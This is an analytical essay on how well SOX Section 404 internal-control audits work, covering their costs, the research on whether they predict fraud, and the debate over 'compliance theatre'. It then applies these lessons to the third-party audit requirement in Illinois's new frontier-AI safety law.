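The same control failure can receive different grades at different companies. The PCAOB graded one as a significant deficiency where each sale was small and managers looked into odd profit margins every month, because they would probably notice a large error. It graded a similar failure as a material weakness at a company where salespeople often changed the terms of sales, single sales were frequently material, and margins varied so much that a monthly review would reveal little. That company had also recorded material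 amounts of revenue incorrectly in the past.

The grade of a deficiency determines what investors learn. If a material weakness exists at the end of the year, the auditor must give an adverse opinion on the controls, and the managers must disclose the weakness and may not call their controls effective. The auditor reports a significant deficiency in writing to the managers and the audit committee, the board members who oversee the accounts, but the company can still receive a clean opinion. A company can also receive a clean opinion if it discovers a material weakness in June, fixes it, and runs the new control long enough for the auditor to test it before the year ends.

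In 2004, the auditor of a large company signed one opinion on the accounts, a second on the managers' assessment of their controls, and a third on the controls themselves.

### The forecast and the bill

The SEC estimated in 2003 that Section 404(a) would cost $1.24 billion a year, or about $91,000 per company. Critics often compare the per-company figure with a survey published in March 2005 by Financial Executives International, an association of finance officers. The 217 companies in that survey spent an average of $4.36 million on the first year, 48 times as much.

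The comparison is unfair to the SEC in three ways. First, the SEC's figure is a three-year average, and the SEC assumed that the work in the second and third years would be 75% lower than in the first. If the first year costs 100, each of the next two costs 25, and the average is 50. The implied forecast for the first year was therefore twice the SEC's figure, or about $182,000.

The SEC's forecast also left out the auditor's attestation, which many people had warned might be expensive, and indirect costs such as discouraging companies from listing their shares. Attestation fees made up about $1.3 million of the average cost in the survey. Without them, the companies spent an average of about $3.06 million, 17 times the implied first-year forecast.

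The remaining problem is that the SEC's average and the survey cover companies of different sizes. The SEC's average covered more than 13,000 companies, many of them tiny, and the SEC expected large ones to pay far more. The companies in the survey had average revenues of about $5 billion.

Another 2005 survey, which the consultancy CRA International conducted for the four largest accounting firms, separates companies by size. These firms had less reason than finance officers to exaggerate the cost. *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley* (Cunningham, 2025) reports the survey's average costs as $7.3 million for larger companies and $1.5 million for smaller ones. Even if half of the $1.5 million went to auditors, the smaller companies spent about four times the SEC's implied forecast on everything else. Even these were not the smallest companies, which did not yet have to comply. The SEC's forecast was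 clearly much too low, but by considerably less than a factor of 48.

### What the PCAOB criticised in 2005

The PCAOB was an early critic of audits done under its own standard. In a policy statement in May 2005, it urged auditors to fit their work to each client's risks instead of applying standard checklists, which could lead them to spend too much time on low-risk areas and too little on high-risk ones. It also urged them to combine the audit of controls with the audit of the accounts and to make more use of tests the company's own staff had already done.

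In November 2005, the PCAOB reported that many first-year audits had been less effective and less efficient than it had intended. It attributed this partly to the short timetable and a shortage of people experienced in testing controls. Some companies also had to fix controls they had neglected for years. US law had required public companies to maintain adequate accounting controls since 1977, so part of the cost of Section 404 was for work that companies should already have done.

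Auditors could fairly reply that the standard had pushed them in this direction. It gave them some discretion, such as skipping redundant controls, but it also required a walkthrough for every major type of transaction and yearly evidence on each relevant way a significant account could be wrong. Partners who did too little risked trouble with the PCAOB's inspectors and an embarrassing failure, so even though extra work annoyed the client, following a checklist was a sensible way to protect themselves.

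The COSO framework had been available for more than a decade when the first Section 404 audits began, and auditors and companies largely agreed on what good control looked like. The audits still went badly because there was no settled view of how much evidence was enough.

### The repair of 2007 and the exemptions

The PCAOB replaced the standard with *Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007), which applied to financial years ending on or after 15 November of that year and is still in force under a new number. Under its "top-down" approach, the auditor begins with the accounts as a whole and with controls that affect the entire company, identifies where a material error is most likely, and only then chooses individual controls to test. The auditor gives more attention to areas with a higher risk of a material weakness. At the pump company, the auditor would still examine year-end revenue thoroughly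 but could do much less work on a simple, stable payroll.

The new standard dropped the separate opinion on management's assessment. It also changed the definition of a material weakness from "more than a remote likelihood" of a material misstatement to "a reasonable possibility" of one. This did not formally change the threshold, because the old standard had defined anything more than remote as at least reasonably possible. But the PCAOB was concerned that some auditors had understood "more than remote" to include quite improbable errors.

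Managers had no detailed guidance of their own in the first years, and many followed the auditors' standard. The SEC's *Commission Guidance Regarding Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2007) gave them a top-down, risk-based method to use instead.

Congress and the SEC then exempted many companies from the requirement that an auditor attest to their internal controls. The Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), describes three exemptions.

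- In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act permanently exempted companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares. The SEC had repeatedly postponed their start date, so they had never had to comply.
- In 2012 the JOBS Act exempted "emerging growth companies", which are mostly newly listed, for up to five years. Their annual revenue must stay below a limit that is now $1.235 billion.
- In 2020 the SEC exempted companies with less than $700 million of publicly held shares and less than $100 million in revenue. Many biotechnology firms qualify, because they spend years developing a drug before they sell anything.

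Managers at all these companies must still assess their own controls. For 2020, Cunningham cites counts of 6,205 filings under Section 404(a) and 3,142 under Section 404(b).

### What Section 404 costs now

Nobody can measure the current cost precisely, because auditors rarely bill separately for their work on controls and companies use the same staff and software for other purposes. The GAO instead looked at what happened to total audit fees when companies lost their exemption between 2019 and 2023. In a sample of 98 companies, the median increase in the year they lost it was $219,000, or 13%. Fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, perhaps because some companies paid for a rehearsal, and they rose by a median of another $47,000 the year after. Among companies with similar revenues, the GAO found that audit fees were 19% higher for those without an exemption. It warns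 that the sample does not represent all public companies.

The audit premium seems to have been larger at first. According to an earlier study that the GAO cites, between 2004 and 2007 audit fees rose by more than 50% in the year a company lost its exempt status, compared with about 8% for companies that already had to comply. The two studies used different samples, and ordinary audit fees have changed since then, so this is only rough evidence that the repair worked.

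Smaller companies pay less in total but more in proportion to their size, because part of the work costs about the same at any company. A representative of one exempt biotechnology company expected that losing the exemption would double its audit fees from $500,000 to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs.

Sources disagree about whether costs are still rising. Surveys by the consultancy Protiviti show internal costs roughly flat from 2016 to 2023. But an audit committee member told the GAO that the hours auditors spent testing controls at one company had grown from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, and blamed the PCAOB's changing demands. PCAOB officials replied that the standard has not changed since 2007 and that they apply it as they always have.

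### Whether process has displaced performance

Cunningham, who directs a centre for corporate governance at the University of Delaware, testified in June 2025 to a House subcommittee that was considering wider exemptions. The testimony describes Section 404 as part of a system that "too often prioritizes process over performance".

The argument builds on Power's point in *The Audit Society*, which Cunningham cites, that organisations rearrange themselves to suit their auditors. Over time, being easy to audit can become more important than being effective. The pump company might stop having an experienced accountant read each contract and use a twelve-box form instead, because an auditor can check a form more easily than a judgment. In the last step of the argument, documentation crowds out harder work. Audit teams that spend their hours testing controls have less time for difficult accounting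 judgments, which often cause the errors that companies later have to correct.

The crowding-out claim matters most, but the evidence for it is thin. In the testimony, Cunningham attributes it to practitioners and gives no figures for how auditors divided their time before and after the law. Cunningham also cites the many restatements since 2002, but what these imply depends on how well control opinions predict accounting errors. The testimony slightly overstates the growth in costs. Cunningham lists a $1,000 rise in Protiviti's average cost, from $1.338 million in 2016 to $1.339 million in 2018, among the signs of a growing burden.

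Defenders reply that control audits find problems that audits of the accounts miss. Cunningham reports that EY and Deloitte made this point to the SEC in 2019, when it was considering the latest exemption. An auditor who finds this year's revenue figure correct has learned little about whether next year's figure will be correct. Investors also rely on quarterly figures, which nobody fully audits, and sound controls are the main reason to trust them. Several audit committee members told the GAO that having an auditor attest to controls makes a company's accounting more rigorous and disciplined.

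Accounting firms earn fees from this work, and audit committee members may be reluctant to call a process they oversee useless. But Cunningham's argument has a weakness regardless of their motives, because a paper trail is useful to people other than the auditor. If the accountant at the pump company resigns, a successor who sees shipping terms mentioned on a form will know to check them. A control that is easy to audit may be worse than an expert's judgment but still much better than what many companies had before.

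### Compliance theatre and three things it resembles

Critics of Section 404 often dismiss its first years as box-ticking. That term covers several problems with different remedies. Only one is compliance theatre, in which the evidence of compliance does nothing to lower the risk. The pump company's contract review can illustrate each problem.

- **Start-up cost.** The company pays consultants to chart its sales process for the first time. The bill shrinks in later years even if the rules stay the same, and the control may work well.
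- **Over-documentation.** The accountant reads each contract carefully and then fills in four pages where one line would do. Dropping the paperwork would save money at no risk, but dropping the review would let errors through.
- **Compliance theatre.** The procedure requires the accountant only to confirm that each contract has a signature and a date. The accountant does so faithfully, the auditor confirms it, and contracts with the wrong shipping terms go through anyway. The company could abandon the whole exercise without making an error more likely.
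- **Fraud.** Nobody looks at the contracts, and someone backdates the initials the night before the auditor arrives. The evidence is false, and the person who produced it knows that.

An activity is therefore theatre if stopping it would not raise the risk. This test works best on a single control or procedure, since one company can have all four problems at once. It is hard to apply because nobody can observe the risk directly. The best substitute is to compare companies that have to comply with similar companies that don't.

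Start-up costs explain part of the trouble between 2004 and 2007. The average compliance cost in Financial Executives International's surveys fell to about $2.9 million for 2006, a third less than in the first year, while the original standard was still in force. Experience may not account for the whole fall, because different companies answered each year and the PCAOB's 2005 advice may have helped. The drop was much smaller than the 75% the SEC had assumed, which suggests that much of the expense came from the rules themselves.

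The evidence is strongest for over-documentation. The PCAOB complained about it in 2005 and in 2007 eliminated procedures it considered unnecessary. Managers and auditors had often tested the same controls separately, and poor paperwork could count against a company even if its controls worked.

There was probably some theatre as well, because auditors who tested controls over accounts very unlikely to contain a material error produced evidence but hardly reduced risk. However, the figures in Cunningham's testimony do not support the idea that theatre was the main result. By the end of 2006, 733 companies had reported material weaknesses, and 59% of them corrected the problem within a year. Cunningham stresses that 30% were still reporting the same weakness three years later. Still, several hundred companies changed their conduct by fixing a serious flaw soon after they had to disclose it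 publicly.

A 2010 study by Peter Iliev comes closer to the proper test by comparing companies just above the size at which Section 404 applied with companies just below it. Those that had to comply made less use of discretionary accruals, the accounting estimates that managers can adjust to make profits look better. Cunningham accepts that curbing this kind of manipulation may be the law's greatest success, but notes that the evidence from later years is mixed. Lower discretionary accruals do not prove that the accounts were more accurate, and the study provides no evidence about the largest companies. But it suggests that the smaller companies that had to comply would have managed their earnings more without the rule.

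The second premise of the pessimistic forecast, that extending audits to internal controls at first produced compliance theatre, is therefore too strong. The early audits were more often wasteful than empty. Much of the waste came from a rushed timetable and a demanding standard, and regulators reduced it while keeping the outside auditor.

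## How much a clean internal-control opinion tells the reader

Under Section 404, auditors give investors a short opinion on each larger company's internal controls, and most of these opinions are clean. A clean opinion is useful to a reader only if it changes their estimate of how likely the company is to have a material weakness.

Suppose that 10% of 1,000 companies have a material weakness at year-end, that auditors report 30% of those weaknesses, and that they wrongly report one at 2% of the sound companies.

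| | Adverse opinion | Clean opinion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material weakness | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Sound controls | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 48 | 952 | 1,000 |

Before reading any opinion, an investor would put the chance of a weakness at 10%. A clean opinion lowers that chance to 70 out of 952, or about 7.4%, and an adverse opinion raises it to 30 out of 48, or 62.5%.

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why an adverse opinion changes the odds of a weakness much more than a clean one does. Those odds start at 1 to 9. A clean opinion goes to 70% of weak companies and 98% of sound ones, so it multiplies the odds by 0.70/0.98, or about 0.71. An adverse opinion goes to the remaining 30% and 2%, so it multiplies them by 0.30/0.02, or 15.

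The value of a clean opinion depends mainly on the share of weaknesses that auditors report. If they reported 80%, a clean opinion would cut the chance of a weakness to about 2.2%. False alarms matter more for an adverse opinion. If auditors wrongly flagged 5% of sound companies, the chance of a weakness after an adverse opinion would be only 40%, while the chance after a clean opinion would barely change.

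The 2% in the example is a guess. False alarms are probably uncommon, because an auditor who gives an adverse opinion has to describe a specific flaw to a client who would rather not hear about it. The 30% has better support, from research on restatements.

### How many weaknesses auditors report

Researchers can't normally observe a weakness that nobody reported, so Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that later restated their accounts and turned out to have had weak controls at the time of the misstatement. Only 32.4% of these companies had reported a material weakness in the control reports that accompanied their original accounts. The others had told investors that their controls were effective.

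Other samples give similar or lower figures. *The effectiveness of the auditor's opinion on the internal controls over financial reporting* (Radu and Segalin Zanella, 2022) covers 53 companies that restated their accounts between 2005 and 2018. Of these, 34% had received an adverse opinion during the period of the misstatement or the year before. With so few companies, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. In a larger study by Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu, summarised by Global Compliance News, only 134 (20%) of 659 companies that restated between November 2004 and the end of 2010 had reported a weakness beforehand.

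These percentages may understate how many weaknesses auditors catch. If an auditor finds a weakness and the company corrects its accounts before publishing them, there is no restatement, so the sample omits that success. Hindsight also adds to the apparent misses. Managers cited ineffective controls in 93 of the 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023 that the GAO reviewed, but some of those flaws may have looked minor until the accounts turned out to be wrong. But nobody counts the weaknesses that auditors missed and that never led to a restatement, so the true reporting rate could be well above or below 30%. Even if it were 50%, a clean opinion in the example would lower the chance of a weakness only to about 5.4%.

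Auditors test samples, so they miss some weaknesses by chance, but chance does not explain the pattern that Rice and Weber found. Companies were less likely to report an existing weakness if they needed to raise outside capital or paid their auditor more for non-audit services. They were more likely to report one if the auditor had put in more effort, or if the auditor or the managers had recently changed. New managers can blame a weakness on their predecessors. Larger companies and clients of the biggest accounting firms also reported fewer of their weaknesses, although problems at large companies may be harder to find.

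Regulators did little to correct these incentives. The American Accounting Association, describing the study of 659 companies, reports no evidence that companies suffered for failing to disclose a weakness, even where the misstatement was probably intentional. Companies that restated their accounts were more likely to be penalized if they had already disclosed a weakness. This may be because an earlier disclosure helps prove that managers knew about the problem.

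In *The ineffectiveness of internal controls reporting* (2011), the law professor Larry Ribstein, a critic of the Act, presented the 32.4% finding as evidence on whether the reduction in fraud was worth the cost. The finding is good evidence that clean opinions are unreliable. It shows little about how much fraud the audits prevented, because the sample includes only companies with misstated accounts and so leaves out the misstatements that better controls prevented.

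*SOX after Ten Years*, a review of more than 120 studies of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, reports that the share of companies whose auditor gave an adverse opinion on internal control fell from 16.9% in 2005 to 2.4% in 2010 (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014). Much of the fall could reflect real repairs. But Rice and Weber found that companies were also reporting a smaller proportion of their existing weaknesses, so some of the fall was probably due to underreporting.

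### Whether fraud follows an adverse opinion

If adverse opinions are informative, companies that receive them should run into trouble more often than companies that receive clean ones. Donelson, Ege and McInnis (2015), in *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud*, tested this on 14,093 internal-control opinions, 1,488 of them adverse, for financial years ending between November 2004 and December 2007. They checked whether accounting fraud came to light at the company within three years of each opinion, counting only settled shareholder lawsuits and government enforcement actions that alleged intent.

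The counts imply that fraud came to light after 36 of the 1,488 adverse opinions (2.4%) and 189 of the 12,605 clean ones (1.5%). The rate for all opinions was 1.6%, so fraud was about a tenth of a percentage point less likely to come to light after a clean opinion than after opinions overall.

The raw figures understate the link between adverse opinions and fraud, because large companies had fewer reported weaknesses but more fraud cases. Among companies paired by size, growth and financial health, fraud followed 2.49% of the adverse opinions and 0.92% of the clean ones, a ratio of 2.7. This comparison may slightly overstate the link, because the companies with clean opinions had no reported weakness in any year of the study, which an investor reading a clean opinion in 2005 could not have known.

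Both the GAO and the American Accounting Association's *Much criticized though it has been, this financial rule* (2017) state that reports of weaknesses preceded 36 of 127 frauds, or 28%. However, the 36 appear to be yearly opinions, and several opinions can precede the same fraud, so the comparable total is the 225 opinions that preceded a fraud. Of those, 16% reported weaknesses and 84% were clean.

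Donelson and colleagues found that only "entity-level" weaknesses, which affect the whole company, predicted fraud. An accounting department without enough trained staff is one example. Weaknesses in a single account or process, such as the pump company's contract review, did not predict fraud. Of the 27 frauds already under way when the auditor gave an adverse opinion, just five were in an area where the auditor had reported a weakness. This pattern makes sense if senior managers commit most large frauds. Plaintiffs or regulators named the chief executive or the finance chief in 115 of the 127 cases, and people in those positions can tell an accountant to ignore a contract. The result supports the PCAOB's decision in 2007 to make auditors begin with company-wide controls.

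An adverse opinion could also attract lawyers and regulators, who then uncover frauds that would have stayed hidden at other companies. But the researchers found that only three of the 36 legal complaints mentioned the reported weakness, and dropping those three did not change the result. Companies with weaknesses also scored higher on an index of suspicious patterns in their accounts, a measure that does not depend on anyone investigating the company. Adverse opinions therefore do seem to signal a higher risk of fraud, but no fraud came to light after more than 97% of them.

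The evidence on restatements in general is less consistent. The GAO cites a 2019 study in which reported weaknesses were associated with restatements, but also a 2024 Center for Audit Quality report in which adverse reports did not predict them. This may be partly because many adverse opinions are issued after the problem is public. In 2021 the share of adverse reports in the finance industry rose from 9.5% to 18.8%. Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures* links the increase to regulatory guidance that led many special purpose acquisition companies (shell companies that raise money to buy a business) to restate their accounts. Investors in those companies could learn of the problem from the restatements, without an auditor's report.

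### What investors do with the news

Investors seem to react badly when companies disclose weak controls, even without an auditor's opinion. Beneish, Billings and Hodder (2008), in *Internal control weaknesses and information uncertainty*, studied 330 companies that disclosed weaknesses under Section 302, a part of the Act that does not require an auditor's opinion. Their shares returned 1.8% less than expected around the announcement.

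Audited reports may also affect the cost of equity, the yearly return shareholders demand for holding a company's stock. Ashbaugh-Skaife, Collins and colleagues (2009), in *The Effect of SOX Internal Control Deficiencies on Firm Risk and Cost of Equity*, found that the cost of equity changed by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points after an auditor confirmed that a company's controls had become better or worse. On $100 million of equity, that is $500,000 to $1.5 million a year.

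Ogneva, Subramanyam and Raghunandan (2007), in *Internal control weakness and cost of equity*, reached a different conclusion. Companies with weaknesses in their first Section 404 reports had a higher cost of equity, but the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for other company characteristics and for bias in analysts' forecasts. Risky companies tend to have poor controls, and investors would demand a higher return from them anyway.

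Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues removed some of this problem by following the same companies over time. But a company that repairs its controls often also replaces managers and directors and hires a better-qualified finance chief, as Coates and Srinivasan point out, and investors may be responding to the new people. The new people may also explain why *The effect of SOX internal control deficiencies and their remediation on accrual quality*, by Ashbaugh-Skaife, Collins and colleagues, found that accounting estimates became more reliable after auditors confirmed a repair.

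### Comparing companies around the exemption limits

The best way to test whether Section 404 changes companies is to compare those just above and just below an exemption limit. Without such a limit, it is hard to separate the effect of the audit from the riskiness of the company. *On Controlling for Misstatement Risk* describes this as a problem in nearly all research that uses restatements to measure audit quality, and shows that one common statistical correction can introduce its own bias.

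Iliev used the $75 million limit to estimate the effects of compliance in *The effect of SOX section 404* (2010). Compliance reduced the use of discretionary accruals, but it raised audit fees by 86%, or about $528,000 for the average company in the sample, which had a market value of roughly $135 million. On balance, compliance lowered the market value of small companies. Investors apparently expected the costs to exceed the benefits, at least under the expensive original standard. A company's share price doesn't reflect any benefit to other people, such as investors who trust the whole market more because its companies have to comply.

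A later comparison around the same limit was less favourable. In a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Jenny McCallen and three other accounting professors describe a study of companies with between $25 million and $125 million of publicly held shares from 2004 to 2015. Companies that needed an auditor's opinion on controls paid about 50% more in audit fees. The researchers found no evidence that these companies had fewer restatements or manipulated their accruals less, or that audited reports of weaknesses predicted restatements better than reports by managers alone.

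The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. In 2004, companies below the limit did not have to comply with any of Section 404, so Iliev measured the effect of the whole section. From late 2007 their managers had to assess controls too, so for most of its period the later study measured what an auditor adds to the managers' own assessment. Together, the studies provide some evidence that Section 404 improved accounting at small companies, but little that the auditor's part was responsible.

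The SEC provided another test in 2020, when it exempted companies with less than $100 million in revenue from the internal control audit. *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit Requirement* (McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, 2024) compared changes at newly exempt companies with changes at companies just above the revenue limit. It found no evidence of more material weaknesses or misstatements at the exempt companies, which rarely paid for a control audit voluntarily. This is among the strongest evidence against the value of the auditor's opinion. However, controls built for an auditor may take years to decay, and weaknesses can increase unnoticed if fewer people are looking for them.

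Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. According to the legal blog freewritings.law (2018), the researchers compared the growth of audit fees at exempt and non-exempt companies. They weighed this saving against $719 million of lower operating performance at companies that failed to report ineffective controls and so did not fix them. They also estimated that this failure to report delayed a $935 million fall in market value.

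Adding the two losses together would be a mistake. A delayed fall in the share price hurts people who buy too early but helps those who sell to them, so much of the $935 million is a transfer between investors. The $719 million is closer to a real loss and is nearly twice the saving in fees. But it depends on the assumption that these companies would have performed better if they had fixed their controls, and poor management may cause both the weak controls and the losses. The saving is also incomplete because it leaves out staff time. As Ge and colleagues note, all exempt companies share the saving, while the losses fall on shareholders of the few that misreport.

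The comparisons at the exemption limits support a causal reading better than this estimate does, but they could easily miss a moderate benefit. SEC figures reproduced by the GAO show that from 2014 to 2016, about 2.7% of mid-sized companies subject to the control audit made a material restatement each year, compared with 2.5% of small exempt companies (not counting emerging growth companies). If the audit reduced a group's rate from 2.7% to 2.0%, it would prevent about a quarter of serious misstatements. By the usual formula, a study would need more than 7,000 yearly observations on each side of the exemption limit to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Financial researchers can sometimes collect that many, but a study of frontier AI developers could not, because there are only a handful of them.

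Nobody has a good estimate of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's effect on the largest companies. Coates and Srinivasan explain that the Act applied to all of them at once, which left no comparable exempt group. They conclude that research has not settled whether the Act's benefits exceed its costs, partly because audit fees are much easier to measure than prevented fraud.

### What "theatre" gets right and wrong

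Critics who call Section 404 theatre are right about the clean opinion. It barely changes the odds that a company has a control weakness or a fraud, and a company that wrongly receives one has had little to fear from regulators. An investor reassured by a clean opinion is relying mainly on the fact that most companies have sound controls anyway.

But an audit can lead companies to fix weaknesses even when its opinion tells the reader little. Suppose that 15% of the companies in the illustrative group would have a material weakness if nobody audited their controls, and that the audits lead a third of those companies to fix the problem before the end of the year. That leaves 10%, the figure the example started with. A clean opinion still lowers the chance of a weakness only from 10% to 7.4%, although the audits have already prevented 50 weaknesses. Comparing companies that received clean and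 adverse opinions cannot reveal this benefit, since it applies to both groups.

Companies describe the effect of the audits in much the same way. In a 2013 GAO survey, which Coates and Srinivasan summarise, 80% of respondents said that the auditor's attestation had improved their controls, but only 30% said that it had raised investors' confidence in their company. Only a quarter of the companies surveyed replied, and managers may not want to admit that they spent money for nothing. But a wish to defend the expense would have given them reason to claim both benefits, so it does not easily explain the gap between the two figures.

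Some of the repairs may be superficial. In the matched comparison by Donelson and colleagues, 35 adverse opinions preceded a fraud scandal, and in 18 of those cases the company then received a clean opinion on its controls before the fraud came out. The researchers suggest that managers may have done enough to satisfy the auditor without fixing the underlying problem. Or the repairs may have been genuine but come too late to stop a fraud already under way.

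Section 404 as a whole was probably not theatre, because the small companies Iliev studied managed their earnings less when they had to comply. The auditor's part may have been theatre at small companies, where the best comparisons have found a cost and no clear benefit. Investors could judge better if they saw what the audits found and what the company fixed, including weaknesses repaired before year-end, which a clean opinion leaves out.

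## What auditors of frontier AI developers are asked to certify

Illinois legislators want auditors of AI developers to give a fuller report than investors get under Section 404, including the auditors' methods, findings and recommendations. The legislators have been much less specific about the criteria for the audits.

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes for the bill of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. California and New York already had safety and reporting laws for large AI developers, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini describes most of the Illinois Act as modelled on them. The main addition is the audit, which the law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents as a move from transparency to verification, because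 the other laws rely on what developers report about themselves.

The Illinois audit clause is worded much like an earlier one in California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Both require certain developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance and assess their internal controls. SB 1047 would also have had a state agency issue binding requirements for those audits, but the Illinois legislators adopted the audit without giving anyone that job.

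### Which developers and which risks

The audit requirement applies to a "large frontier developer", a company that has used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model, including later fine-tuning, and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train an equally powerful model without needing an audit.

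The Act is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Bad medical advice to one patient and bias in hiring software are outside this definition, so a developer could have serious problems of that kind and still pass its audit.

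The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to follow a safety framework and to hire an auditor begin a year later. A company that first meets the two tests after that date has 90 days before the audit duty applies. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so some of the first reports may not appear until 2029.

### Compliance with Section 10

The auditor examines compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which requires a large developer to do the following.

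- Write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework, which is the developer's own document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and review it at least once a year.
- Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, including a summary of the risk assessments and of any part outside evaluators played in them.
- Send the state's emergency management agency regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models inside the company, normally every three months.
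- Refrain from materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework.

The audit covers only the developer's obligations under Section 10 of the Illinois Act. The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours is in Section 15 and the protections for whistleblowers are in Section 20, so the auditor does not have to check either. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, describes the audit more broadly, as covering the developer's obligations under the Act. The drafting is not quite consistent, because a later clause about equivalent federal rules refers to audits of risk assessments and incident reporting, as though the Illinois audits covered both. A cautious developer might ask its auditor to include incident reporting anyway.

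### A framework written by the developer

Most of what the auditor checks comes from the developer's framework. The Act lists ten topics that the framework must address, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, the security of model weights, and the use of outside assessors. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each topic, but the Act sets no threshold, test or safeguard of its own.

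Suppose one developer's framework bars the release of any model that helps a novice complete more than 20% of the steps in a weapons test, and requires two outside teams to run the test. Under pressure to release a model, the developer uses only one. Its auditor must report this if it is a material deviation, and the state Attorney General can seek a penalty because breaking one's own framework is a violation. A second developer's framework commits senior staff to "consider relevant evaluations" before a release. They glance at one quick test and approve the model. The second developer has complied with its framework even though it did less than the first to find out whether its model is dangerous.

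This gives developers a reason to make few promises and keep them vague. They can also change their promises without anyone's approval. A developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If the first developer had reduced its requirement to one outside team before the release, the auditor would have had no deviation to report. The auditor would check that the developer published the change and gave a reason for it, but the Act does not require the auditor to assess whether the reason was good.

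An accountant who followed the IAASB's rules on suitable criteria might have to turn down the second developer or narrow the job to the parts of the framework specific enough to check. Section 404 avoids much of this problem because an outside body wrote the definition of effective control, even though managers design their own controls.

The Illinois audit isn't entirely circular, because a developer has to write something on all ten topics, and journalists and rivals can compare the published frameworks. One of the topics is how the developer incorporates national and international standards, so outside criteria could become part of the audit as they develop, if developers choose to adopt them.

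The ban on misleading statements could matter more. It is part of Section 10, so an auditor who finds that a developer complied with Section 10 is also vouching for the developer's public statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose the second developer announces that its model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons, while an internal test suggests that it does. That statement may break the law, however vague the developer's framework is, and the auditor has to compare it with the evidence about the model. The Act excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and auditors may interpret this part of their job narrowly. But even a narrow check of public statements against internal test results would give readers information that the framework alone can't.

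### What the auditor must report

The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10. The report must also describe and explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. The Act does not define "substantially" or "material". Materiality depends on the decisions an audit's users make, and both the users and their decisions are less clear for an AI audit than for a financial one. A skipped test on a model that later proved harmless might seem trivial to an investor but serious to a biosecurity official.

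The Act also does not specify how confident the auditor must be. Accountants normally use the word "audit" for work that gives reasonable assurance, and the requirement to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" suggests the same level. In finance, regulators can set or change such standards. US securities law, reproduced in OpenJurist's *15 USC 78j1*, requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards, as may be modified or supplemented" by the SEC. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, as the PCAOB's *Auditing Standards* explain, also directs the PCAOB to set auditing standards by rule. The Illinois Act gives no one the power to set or modify auditing standards.

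The auditor must also provide a "detailed assessment" of the developer's internal controls, including whether the developer has put senior people in charge of compliance and given them enough authority. Section 404 auditors have to reach a conclusion about the controls, but an auditor in Illinois could describe weak controls at length and still find substantial compliance.

A description may be more useful to a careful reader than a verdict, since investors learn little from a clean Section 404 opinion. In the Illinois report, the auditor must explain how it worked and what kinds of information it reviewed. The report also seems to cover compliance over the year, so a developer that broke its framework in June and fixed the problem in July would still have a deviation in its report.

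The lead auditor must sign the report, which must also list the people who worked on it and disclose their conflicts of interest. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could qualify by hiring such experts, and a technical organisation would not need to employ an accountant. The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The Act does not require auditors to hold a licence.

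### Access and redaction

Auditors are entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The Act does not mention letting auditors run the models. An auditor might argue that running a model is necessary to check a claim about what it can do, and a developer might reply that the test logs are enough.

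The developer may impose security rules to protect its trade secrets and cybersecurity, national security or public safety. It can make the auditor read documents on its premises, and restrict copying and note-taking. Some of these restrictions are sensible, since leaked instructions for defeating a model's safeguards would be dangerous. But the PCAOB requires financial auditors to document their work well enough for an experienced auditor with no connection to the job to understand it, and to keep that documentation for seven years. An AI auditor who can't take notes may have trouble showing later what the conclusion was based on.

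Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a "high-level summary" of the findings. The developer chooses what to redact, but each redaction must be necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must also describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The Act does not require the auditor to confirm that the redacted version is fair. The developer is also responsible for the summary, which is probably the only part most people will read, whereas investors reading financial reports see the auditor's own words. The developer would violate Section 10 if it gave a materially misleading account of its own compliance.

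The state also gets a redacted copy. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still make the permitted redactions. Another clause exempts any unredacted report in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters evidently thought officials might obtain one, perhaps during a lawsuit. The developer must keep the full report while a model is deployed and for five years afterward.

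### Penalties and the comparison with Section 404

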